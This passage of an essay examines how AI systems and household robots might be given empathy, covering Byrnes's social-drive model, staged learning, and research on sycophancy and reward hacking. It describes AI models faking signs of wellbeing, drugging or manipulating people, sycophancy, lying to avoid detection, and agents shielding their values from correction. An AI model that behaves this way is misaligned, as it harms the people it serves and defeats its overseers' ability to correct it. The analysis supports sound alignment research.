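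The predictor also needs some protection against unlearning. If it kept updating while a woman thought about her friend in an empty room, it might learn to treat those thoughts as false alarms, because no face or voice is present. An earlier version of the sketch describes a pause in learning for the case of spiders. The same pause could prevent unlearning here, because the predictor can still respond to her thoughts while it isn't updating. Extending the pause to absent friends is an inference from Byrnes's theory.

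An agent that can detect a person must still learn to detect how that person feels. Byrnes, like Yoshida and Man, has the learner start from its own states. Suppose a woman has learned a concept of pleasure from her own feelings and has noticed that she smiles when she feels it. A separate predictor has learned to link that concept to her brain's innate signal for pleasure, and it updates only while she is paying attention to her own feelings.

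A woman's friend Zoe walks in smiling. The woman's person detector briefly shifts her attention from her own feelings to Zoe. Zoe's smile brings the concept of pleasure to mind, and the predictor responds as if the woman felt pleasure herself. Because the person detector is active at that moment, her innate circuits treat the response as information about Zoe. The predictor isn't updating, so it doesn't learn to ignore the concept just because the woman feels no pleasure.

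Byrnes stresses that this takes a fraction of a second and needs no deliberate effort to see things from Zoe's point of view. It also works only for feelings. If the woman imagines that Zoe is looking at a saxophone, her innate circuits can't use the thought because they can't represent saxophones. They can represent pleasure, pain and a racing heart because those are states of her own body.

With this mechanism, the innate rule that makes a friend's suffering unpleasant could stay the same for life while the woman learned to recognise more kinds of suffering. Engineers who copied the design would build in the rule, the crude signs that identify a person, and the pauses in updating. They could then let the robot live among people from the start.

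It also works better than the self-decoder for people who express themselves differently. Anything the woman knows can bring a concept of pain to mind, so she can learn that a certain friend goes quiet when hurt, even though she cries when she is hurt. When a reader suggested that people might have evolved direct responses to facial expressions instead, Byrnes replied that blind people seem to have normal social intuitions.

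The woman still needs a concept of pleasure before she can use it to understand Zoe, but nobody has to schedule this. If Byrnes is right, the fourth premise is true in a weak sense that gives designers no reason to write a curriculum. His account is still a hypothesis, and he suggests that researchers look for the neurons behind the person detector by tracing where the brain's face-detecting circuits send their signals.

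### Errors about who counts

A robot that recognises suffering in its owner may not recognise it in anyone else. To test how well this recognition generalises, researchers have to look for what *Social drives 1* calls false negatives and false positives. A false negative is indifference to a being that is suffering, as when people ignored the suffering of slaves. A false positive is concern for something that can't suffer, such as a teddy bear.

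Tests of whether an agent recognises suffering need to count both the sufferers it misses and the times it responds to suffering that isn't there. A robot that brought a blanket to every object with two eyes would waste much of its time on toys, but it could get a perfect score on a test that counted only the cold people it overlooked. A robot that helped only its owner could do equally well on a test that counted only wasted blankets, even though it would leave visitors shivering.

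Byrnes lists several reasons an observer may fail to sympathise with someone who is suffering. The observer may not be thinking about the sufferer, or may think of them in a way that doesn't set off the person detector, such as by focusing on a deformity instead of the face. The observer may also see the sufferer as an enemy, or believe they are doing fine. In Byrnes's model, the observer's arousal multiplies the response, so sympathy is weaker toward people who seem unimportant. People tend to be more alert around their boss than around a neighbour, so they react more strongly to the boss's feelings even if they like both equally.

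These errors can be motivated. The same motive that makes people look away from a suffering friend can lead them to decide that the friend is exaggerating, or to see the friend as an enemy. A robot with the same drive could learn to do this too, so its false negatives might increase with experience.

The detector's sensitivity would also affect what kind of concern develops. Byrnes imagines a woman, Phoebe, who hardly reacts to people at the edge of her vision or to distant voices, but reacts strongly when someone looks her in the eye. Her social circuits are active mostly when others are thinking about her, so she grows up wanting to be liked more than she wants others to be well. A robot that noticed people only when they spoke to it might similarly become eager to please but overlook someone crying in the next room.

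A detector that relies on crude signs of a person, such as a face, can mistake a teddy bear for a person and miss a woman lying with her back to the robot. Later learning can correct these mistakes if the detector keeps updating, but they may last if it stops early. Similarly, goslings normally learn to follow their mother during a short period after hatching, but those separated from her can become attached to a box or a boot.

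For a future AI, Byrnes would use ordinary machine-learning classifiers to detect human faces and speech. He is inclined to tune the system to people and not to animals, because he thinks it would then treat animals as well as people wanted. The household robot, built this way, would help the neighbour's injured dog only if it expected someone to mind the dog being left hurt. It would fail the first section's test of extending concern to new kinds of being, though Byrnes may accept that to keep its attention on people.

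Researchers would also have to agree on which beings can suffer. Byrnes counts Blake Lemoine's efforts on behalf of LaMDA, a Google chatbot, as a false positive, but takes no position on whether insects can suffer. No training method can settle such cases. An agent raised in stages learns its caregivers' opinions about them, and an agent with an innate detector starts with its designers' opinions.

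Neither the self-decoder experiment nor Byrnes's sketch measures these errors. The Possessor had one Partner, which was always capable of need and always expressed it the same way. A better test would add partners that express need in unfamiliar ways, and objects that copy a hungry agent's display but have no energy to lose. If staging improves generality, staged agents should feed more of the unfamiliar partners without feeding more of the objects.

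### Concepts learned from text

Language models are the main counterexample to the third premise. They have no hunger or pain to start from, and no caregiver mirrors their expressions, yet they can describe what someone with a sprained wrist is likely to feel and need.

Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that pretraining makes human-like motives easier to create. To predict human writing, a model has to learn what people mean by helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty before developers train it to behave well. Natural selection, by contrast, could not make humans care directly about spreading their genes, because until recently humans had no concept of genetic fitness for a motive to attach to.

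Carlsmith adds that researchers who look inside language models often find representations people can interpret. He warns that this evidence is selective, since researchers are more likely to notice representations they understand. He also thinks the motives of current models may turn out to be quite strange.

If he is right about concepts, an agent doesn't need its own body or upbringing to form a usable concept of suffering. A defender of the third premise could reply that the people who wrote the model's training text had both, so the model still depends on bodily and social experience secondhand. That may be true, but if secondhand experience is enough, the practical reason for raising each robot from infancy is gone. A better reply, for a household robot, is that it could know from books that people in pain may go quiet and still not notice that the woman in front of it has just gone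 quiet. Text gives the robot a concept, but the robot still has to connect that concept to what its cameras and microphones pick up.

Carlsmith argues that a model can understand what helpfulness means without being motivated by it, though he thinks it is more likely to acquire a motive if it already has the concept. The model that kept endorsing its trading charter while seldom following it shows how large this gap can be. Learning from text may therefore solve much of the grounding problem without solving the problem of motivation.

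Language models are also usually trained in an order, with concepts first and values later. This is at best weak support for staging, because it differs from the order in the fourth premise: the model learns about other people's feelings without first having any of its own. It is also much simpler than the stages Asada proposes.

One option Byrnes considers is to let an AI watch people, for example in online videos, until it has formed concepts of their emotions. Programmers would then find those concepts inside the system, label them and connect them to the reward. This would give a fixed empathy reward a learned target, even if the AI had no emotions itself. Byrnes leans toward this approach but is unsure whether some of the motives he wants an AI to have would require it to feel something like human emotions.

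### Making self and other overlap

Another approach changes how a model represents other people, without finding a particular concept or rewarding it for anyone's welfare. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned language models on pairs of similar prompts, one about the model itself and one about someone else. This reduced the difference between the model's internal activity on the two prompts.

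The researchers then tested whether the models would deceive someone in a burglary scenario that gave them a reason to send the burglar to the wrong room. The smallest model, Mistral-7B, gave deceptive answers 73.6 per cent of the time before this training and 17.2 per cent afterward. Two larger models gave deceptive answers every time before training. Afterward, the rate fell to 9.3 per cent for the model with 27 billion parameters and 2.7 per cent for the one with 78 billion. The researchers reported little or no loss of general ability.

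These are large changes, but the test measured honesty, not whether the models had become better at recognising suffering or more willing to relieve it. The models may also have become more honest simply because they confused the burglar with themselves and named the room they would choose for themselves.

Too much overlap between a robot's representations of itself and of the person it looks after would make it a worse carer. In Asada's sequence, sympathy requires the agent to tell its own state from the other person's. A robot that represented the woman's needs as its own might bring her a charging cable, which it needs and she doesn't. Engineers would want the robot to give her needs the same kind of importance as its own while still representing them as different needs. That is a different goal from making the two sets of activity as similar as possible.

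The overlap might not last either. Byrnes argues that a learned desire persists only if it keeps predicting reward. If later training rewarded a robot for putting itself first, that training would push it to relearn the difference between itself and others. His own proposal guards against this by pausing updates whenever a concept refers to someone else, but fine-tuning for overlap has no such protection once it ends.

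### When to stop updating

A robot may get its concept of suffering from its own body, from text or from fine-tuning. In each case, its designers have to decide whether to keep adjusting the link between that concept and the robot's reward or to stop at some point. Byrnes calls this the visceral reaction updating dilemma, and in his notes he finds both options unacceptable.

Suppose engineers label examples of suffering for the household robot, and the robot keeps learning from new labels for as long as it operates. It will eventually encounter situations that the labelling system wasn't built for, and the labels will be wrong. For example, a system that relies on facial expressions will label a patient with facial paralysis as calm, and the robot will learn to leave such patients alone.

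If the engineers stop the updates instead, the robot's understanding will keep changing. In its first year, it may have a single concept that covers pain, fear and tiredness. By its tenth year, it may have replaced that concept with a dozen more precise ones, and the old link to its reward may no longer identify anything useful.

A critical period for empathy means that engineers stop adjusting the link between a robot's concepts and other people's feelings at some point, so its timing matters. Evidence from humans offers some hope that this can work. A reader of Byrnes's sketch suggested that someone who saw no human faces for months might lose this link. Byrnes replied that adults can still understand memories from decades ago, which implies that the brain's concepts stay fairly stable after early childhood. If a robot's concepts settle in the same way, engineers could wait until then to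 freeze the link. That would be a reason to let the robot learn about people before freezing what it cares about, though engineers would not need to plan the order of its experiences.

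## Can the agent exploit its empathy reward, and does staging help?

A robot that recognises suffering may still find easier ways to earn its reward than relieving that suffering. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent earns high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. People who favour staging hope that good early training will make an agent dislike such shortcuts before it discovers how much reward they earn.

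### Four ways to cheat

Suppose the household robot's reward rises whenever the woman on the kitchen floor seems to feel better. Instead of helping her, it could:

1. produce signs of happiness without improving her welfare, for example by persuading her to smile for its camera
2. avoid the sight of her distress by mopping another room until she stops crying
3. alter her, by training her over several months to expect little and never complain
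4. give her real pleasure against her wishes, by slipping an opioid into her tea

In the August 2025 essay *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes warns of the first and third. He writes that an AI rewarded for people's signs of happiness could force or modify them to show more of those signs. People do the second when they look away from a suffering friend. As examples of the fourth, *Social drives 1* mentions lobotomies and imaginary "experience machines" that would keep unhappy people in a pleasant simulation with or without their consent.

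Better measurement would stop the robot from gaining by the fake smile. It would also fix the second failure if it covered people the robot can't see. It would only partly fix the third. If the woman is secretly miserable, a perfect measure would reveal it, but if the robot has made her content with neglect, it would still earn its reward under a perfect measure of contentment. Even perfect measurement wouldn't fix the fourth failure, because the woman's pleasure is real. The engineers' mistake there was to reward pleasure regardless of what she wanted.

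The self-decoder in the previous section shows how strongly an empathy reward can favour the first failure. Yoshida and Man's Possessor estimated its Partner's need from the Partner's display. Suppose it had an extra action that made a Partner with an energy of −0.6 look as if its energy were zero. The estimated need would fall from 0.36 to zero, which would add 0.18 to the Possessor's reward at a coupling weight of 0.5. A meal that raised the Partner's energy to −0.5 would lower the estimate only to 0.25, adding 0.055. Changing the display would earn about three times as much reward as feeding the Partner. Yoshida and Man's agents had no such action, so their good behaviour doesn't show that they would have avoided it.

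### What approval has taught language models

For years, developers have trained language models partly on people's reactions, so these models are the best evidence of what such rewards do. The usual problem is sycophancy, flattering users or agreeing with them when they are wrong.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model's sycophancy included validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. It believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

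OpenAI's routine tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it chose to trust the users. It finished the release on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the older version on Monday. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

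OpenAI changed several things at once, so this was not a controlled experiment, and the company called its explanation an early assessment. But the users' approval was genuine, so more accurate ratings would not have prevented the problem.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) shows how approval can reward a model for having a bad effect on people. In its experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't. Those whose chatbot took their side rated themselves about one point more in the right, on a seven-point scale, than the others did. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or do anything else to repair the relationship. Yet they rated the chatbot's replies 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it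 again.

This is a mild case of the third failure, since a short conversation changed how people saw themselves and others, and they liked it. Cheng and colleagues showed that the chatbot's behaviour would get better ratings, but they set up that behaviour themselves, so they didn't show that a model would learn it from ratings. In another part of the study, they gave 11 existing models posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models told the writer they were not in the wrong in 51 per cent of cases.

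### How training amplifies agreement

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose between pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to score well on it without moving too far from where it started. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this makes a model agree more with false beliefs. In the idealised case, the probability of each answer after training is proportional to

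(probability before training) × e^(βr)

where r is the answer's reward and β measures how hard the training pushes. Suppose agreeing with a user's false belief earns a reward of 1 and correcting it earns 0. The table shows how often the trained model would agree.

| Agreement before training | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 54% | 76% | 98% |
| 1% | 3% | 7% | 60% |

If staging could cut the robot's starting rate of flattery or masking from 30 to 1 per cent, it would therefore help a lot under gentle training but much less under heavy training. The formula assumes that training keeps pulling the model back toward its starting point. Without that pull, the lower starting rate would matter even less.

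Shapira and colleagues also show that a reward can score corrections higher on average and still increase agreement, if a few agreeable answers score extremely high. They derive a penalty just large enough to stop agreement with false beliefs from rising above its starting level. In their experiments, learned rewards often favoured agreement, and this shifted the models' behaviour in every set-up.

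A reward for empathy can cause the same trouble even when no human judges the answers. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had a language model write marking guides for 20 values, including empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. The instructions didn't mention sycophancy, but the guide for supportiveness rewarded answers that validated the user's views, and the one for social harmony rewarded avoiding corrections even when the user had the facts wrong.

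Bhattacharjee and colleagues then trained a small model on each guide, and another on a guide that favoured the opposite value. After 1,000 steps, the models trained on the values agreed inappropriately 39.9 per cent of the time, compared with 36.9 per cent for those trained on the opposites. The gap had grown from 0.3 points after ten steps to about 3 points. The effect is small, and the researchers had picked values likely to produce it. When they picked 20 values at random, the gaps went in both directions. Still, the result is a warning to engineers who plan to write "be empathetic" into a reward and let another model do the scoring.

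Sycophancy can also appear without any reward. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five models to imitate replies in a warmer style. According to their 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, this raised the models' error rates on factual and medical questions by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 11.9 points when users said they were sad. Two models trained on the same conversations in a cold style did about as well as the originals, or better. A robot that learned warmth from a kind caregiver might therefore also learn to avoid hard truths, especially with people who are suffering.

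Some of these errors have a rival explanation. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that models change their answers to match other sources as well as users, and that when a user and an outside source back different wrong answers, models more often choose the outside source's answer. On this view, much factual sycophancy comes from models giving too much weight to whatever they have just read. That may explain a wrong date or capital city, but it explains the withdrawn GPT-4o update less naturally, because that update also encouraged anger and impulsive acts.

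### How long a good start lasts

An example with invented numbers illustrates what staging could add. Suppose the household robot earns a reward of 0.5 for helping a person in pain and 0.9 for masking the signs of pain. One robot starts by valuing masking at −0.5 because its caregiver taught it early on to dislike masking. Another had no such lessons and starts at zero. Both value helping at 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, each try at masking moves its value a tenth of the remaining distance toward 0.9.

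| Tries at masking | Value for the unstaged robot | Value for the staged robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.500 |
| 4 | 0.310 | −0.019 |
| 8 | 0.513 | 0.297 |
| 12 | 0.646 | 0.505 |

Masking overtakes helping after 8 tries in the unstaged robot and after 12 in the staged one, so staging delays the switch by four tries. A stronger dislike wouldn't delay it much longer. Even a starting value of −14,000 would delay the switch only until the hundredth try.

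However, a robot that dislikes masking may seldom try it. Many agents explore an action less when they expect it to turn out worse. Suppose each robot chooses masking with probability

1 / (1 + e^((0.5 − V) / 0.1))

where V is its current value for masking. The unstaged robot would then switch after meeting about 270 people in pain, on average, and the staged one after about 30,000. If each met ten a day, the unstaged robot would switch within a month and the staged one after about eight years. This is a much better result for staging, but it depends on the robot learning alone. A thousand staged robots that pooled their experience would meet 30,000 people in three days.

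A capable robot may be able to work out that masking would increase its reward without ever trying it. In that case, an early dislike of masking will protect people only if the robot also tries to keep that dislike, or if its engineers stop its values from changing.

### The trade-off over stopping

Byrnes's August 2025 essay about this choice distinguishes learning that improves an agent's beliefs about the world from learning that adjusts its desires to fit the reward. Learning that Kampala is the capital of Uganda doesn't change what a person wants, but trying a new hobby and loving it does. Engineers could switch off the second kind of learning, but a useful agent has to keep the first.

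If they leave it on, the agent's values fit the reward better and better, including its flaws. Byrnes compares this to a river flowing to the sea. Engineers can block one route, such as masking with a smile, but the agent will tend to learn another. The growing gap in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment is consistent with this, although the experiment covers only 1,000 steps in one small model.

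If they switch it off, the agent keeps whatever values it has at that moment. Those values may depend on the order of its lessons or on the random numbers used to set up its network. In the masking example, both robots would be helping if updates stopped after 5 tries, and both would be masking if updates stopped after 15. Staging would affect the outcome only if updates stopped after 8 to 11 tries.

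A critical period for values is one way of stopping early, so it would preserve accidental lessons along with good ones. If the caregiver disapproved of all medicines that dull pain, the robot might keep treating an ordinary painkiller as masking long after a doctor had prescribed it.

Byrnes considers such accidents the smaller problem, because designers can still make some guesses about them. He worries more about new situations, where an AI's old values may not settle what to do. One of his examples is whether a corrigible AI, roughly one that wants to help people on their own terms, should talk an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith. A person would think it over and notice how each option felt. An AI whose values no longer updated might pick an answer almost at random, or dislike every option and do nothing.

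The household robot might face this if someone had a brain implant that removed the unpleasantness of pain but left the injury. It couldn't tell from its early lessons about blankets and fake smiles whether the implant was relief or another kind of masking.

One reader of the essay replied that models such as Claude Opus already reason in detail about fairly unfamiliar cases, using moral intuitions picked up from text and later training. Byrnes had anticipated part of this objection, arguing that internet text contains so much science fiction that a strange example may be familiar to a model, while a truly new technology or idea would not be. Neither offers a test that could settle the disagreement.

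In his later *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes leans toward letting the AI's values keep updating, as people's do, and relying on the AI to protect the important ones. This approach depends heavily on the AI wanting to keep those values.

### Agents that protect their own values

Byrnes has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted. His concern is that smoking might change what he wants, so he has a reason to avoid it even without thinking it would feel bad. He calls this deliberate incomplete exploration.

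A staged robot could do the same with masking. If it understood that a dozen easy successes would make it prefer masking, and it cared about people's actual welfare, it would have a reason never to start. The 12-try calculation would then no longer apply. An AI might also use more direct means, such as editing its own learning rate.

This is probably the best argument that an early stage could have permanent effects without a critical period. It requires the robot to acquire good values before it understands its own learning well enough to protect them. An agent that reached that understanding with bad values could protect those instead, perhaps by avoiding the lessons its engineers designed to correct it.

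Byrnes thinks capable agents will generally resist changes to their desires if they care about the distant future. A man on a long campaign against nuclear war would refuse a drug that made him content with the world as it is, because the campaign would suffer. But Byrnes calls this a strong default, not a certainty, since people often welcome the ways they change with age. A staged robot might likewise be curious about masking, or see the change as growing wiser.

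No system described in this section has been shown to protect an early concern for others in this way. An agent would also need a lot of self-knowledge, which a robot trained by simple trial and error may never acquire.

### Rewards that depend on thoughts

Another approach is to change what the reward responds to. In Byrnes's example, an all-powerful being called Omega offers him a button that would save 100,000 people from HIV but put a speck of dust in the eye of an alien too far away for anyone on Earth ever to observe. He presses it. The offer gets worse each day, and by the tenth day the button would destroy a planet of billions of peaceful aliens in return for a small bubble tea for his spouse. He refuses, even though nobody would ever know.

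Byrnes compares himself with an AI in a laboratory whose reward depends only on its visible behaviour and the state of the world. The AI breaks a minor rule, gets away with it and benefits. Each success raises the value it places on breaking rules unseen, until it attempts something terrible. Byrnes doesn't do the same because the thought of the dying aliens is itself unpleasant to him. His brain's reward depends on what he is thinking, so he can't escape the punishment by keeping the deed secret.

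A household robot with this kind of reward would gain nothing from masking while it believed the woman was still in pain. It would also gain nothing from leaving the room, unless it could stop thinking about her. The reward therefore addresses the cause of the first two failures, but engineers would have to find the robot's beliefs about her inside its network.

It also gives the robot a new incentive to believe that she is fine, even when she isn't, because the reward depends on what the robot thinks. If she says "I'm all right" through gritted teeth, the robot would have a reason to take her at her word. *Social drives 1* describes people who reason their way out of sympathy like this. A reader of Byrnes's essay made a related point about the aliens, which is that for most of history people saw slaves suffer every day without objecting.

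Such a reward also would not prevent the third and fourth failures, because the robot would correctly believe that the contented or drugged woman felt good. Byrnes thinks rewards of this kind are necessary but not sufficient. Curiosity, for example, also depends on an AI's thoughts, but he expects it to make the AI's motives worse.

He first credited much of his refusal to pausing the person detector's updates when nobody is there, but in the later notes he says he overstated this. The aliens' main protection is that the reward responds to the right thing, his belief about whether they are happy. Pausing updates alone produces phobias and caution, not kindness. This weakens the case for a critical period, which can preserve a robot's concern for others only if something else has already created it.

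### Honesty and the appearance of honesty

If an agent learns to be honest before it discovers the rewards of deception, engineers might still hope to stop the updates in between. In his essay *Alignment by Default*, John Wentworth imagines that the value people intend might be simpler than an exact model of how people collect and judge the training data. A learner that favoured simple ideas would then find the intended value first.

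Byrnes doubts that this holds for honesty. "Don't be misleading" and "don't get caught being misleading" both require the agent to track what someone else believes. But other people react only to what they notice, so the second rule predicts their reactions more directly. He expects an agent to learn the second rule first, in which case stopping early would leave it with the wrong motive.

An upbringing may not prevent this. Suppose a household robot breaks a cup. It receives a penalty of 0.2 in disapproval for owning up, a penalty of 1 if the caregiver sees through a lie, and no penalty for a successful lie. Lying therefore brings a smaller average penalty whenever the caregiver catches fewer than one lie in five. A caregiver who catches every lie will raise a robot that always owns up, but she can't tell from its behaviour whether it values honesty or only avoids getting caught, since it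 would confess either way. The difference appears later, when the robot lives with someone who catches one lie in 20.

In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' training experiments, models rewarded for values such as empathy were already slightly more sycophantic than their counterparts after ten steps, so there was no honest phase for engineers to preserve. That evidence is weak, because many of the marking guides directly rewarded agreement. The study also measured the models' answers, which can't establish their motives.

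Language models may be an exception to Byrnes's argument about order. They learn what honesty means from text before anyone rewards them for seeming honest, so neither the idea of being honest nor the idea of seeming honest has to come first in training. They could still attach the reward to seeming honest.

Byrnes would rather start from an innate desire to understand things. He thinks that people who innately love understanding and hate confusion can come to admire others who share that love, and then to take pride in being clear and truthful themselves. A robot with such pride might confess to breaking the cup even when it could blame the cat. He traces his own scrupulousness to this path, but admits that the mechanism looks convoluted and that some details are still unclear to him. The proposal also depends on an innate dislike of confusion, which an upbringing could not supply, although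 it could supply truthful people to admire.

### Whether a caregiver is harder to fool than a formula

Caregiver scaffolding has an advantage over a fixed reward because a caregiver can notice a trick that nobody foresaw. If the robot starts asking the woman to smile for its camera, a formula that counts smiles will keep rewarding it, but a caregiver can ask why it is doing that. Similarly, OpenAI's expert testers noticed something odd that the company's tests had missed.

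But the robot can flatter, deceive or change a caregiver, which it can't do to a formula. Byrnes argues in his notes that an AI that seeks people's immediate approval will become sycophantic, and that one that seeks their eventual approval may brainwash them. In the GPT-4o case, the added reward from users' reactions seems to have weakened an existing safeguard. The case shows that adding more human approval can make a system worse, but it doesn't show that formulas are safer than people, because OpenAI's account doesn't specify what the main reward signal contained, and that signal may also have come partly from human judgements.

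Much depends on who gives the approval and what they are asked to judge. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three datasets of human choices between answers and found only a weak overall preference for agreement, much of it in cases where agreeing was appropriate. When users made mistaken claims about moral or personal matters, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 percentage points, while annotators for Community Alignment, which gathers diverse values from five countries, slightly favoured the less agreeable one. A caregiver who has thought about what the robot should become may therefore be a better judge than a customer who wants to feel better.

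A long relationship has its own risk, because a robot that has spent years with one caregiver will know which compliments work on her. Even a short profile of the user can have an effect. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put one directly before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini, so it isn't inevitable. Engineers could have strangers judge some of the robot's conduct, or withhold its reward until they had checked how the caregiver was doing weeks later, but neither precaution would help if the robot had changed what she wanted.

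People can exploit the robot too. *Social drives 1* notes that caring about people's feelings gives them a reason to exaggerate or fake those feelings. The owner's son might learn to groan whenever he wanted the robot to stop mopping and bring him a drink. The robot would encourage him whether it used a formula that counts groans or was eager for his approval.

### Whether wanting approval restrains pleasure-maximising

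Preventing the fourth failure requires a motive that makes the robot respect people's wishes even when ignoring them would produce more pleasure. Byrnes looks for this motive in Approval Reward, the pleasure people take in being liked or admired. He thinks it usually outweighs the urge to make others happy by force in humans.

It may not win in a very powerful AI. In the pessimistic part of his notes, Byrnes imagines an AI that wants admiration and gets it by brainwashing people into adoring fans, then altering their brains so that they can feel far more adoration than any human has felt. Approval Reward would then cause the third failure instead of preventing the fourth. The opioid in the tea is a small-scale example of the same problem. The woman would have disapproved beforehand but may be delighted afterwards, so a robot that cares about her later reaction has no reason to hold back.

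A more gradual danger is that the robot respects social norms while slowly shifting them. It might never drug anyone without permission, but always describe sedation a little more warmly than the alternatives, until most people asked for it. Byrnes, arguing the optimistic side, replies that an AI that takes pride in respecting people should notice itself doing this and object. Arguing the pessimistic side, he answers that cultures drift this way without anyone intending it.

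Byrnes supports the optimist with an observation about himself. He worries about being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind, but publicly disagreeing with someone hardly troubles him, even when he knows it will annoy them. If he only wanted approval, the disagreement should trouble him more. He concludes that he is protecting his image of himself as honest, and that motives like this can survive a great imbalance of power, but only in the right kind of mind. One person's introspection is weak evidence for that, especially since he has never held such power.

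The balance between the two drives also matters. An AI with a very strong Sympathy Reward would force pleasure on everyone, and one with a very weak reward would do nothing for them. Byrnes's optimist infers that some strength in between must work. The pessimist mostly accepts this but points out that nobody knows what that strength is. Engineers could look for it by trial and error in a household robot, where a mistake might do little harm, but they could not safely do this with an AI powerful enough to drug a city.
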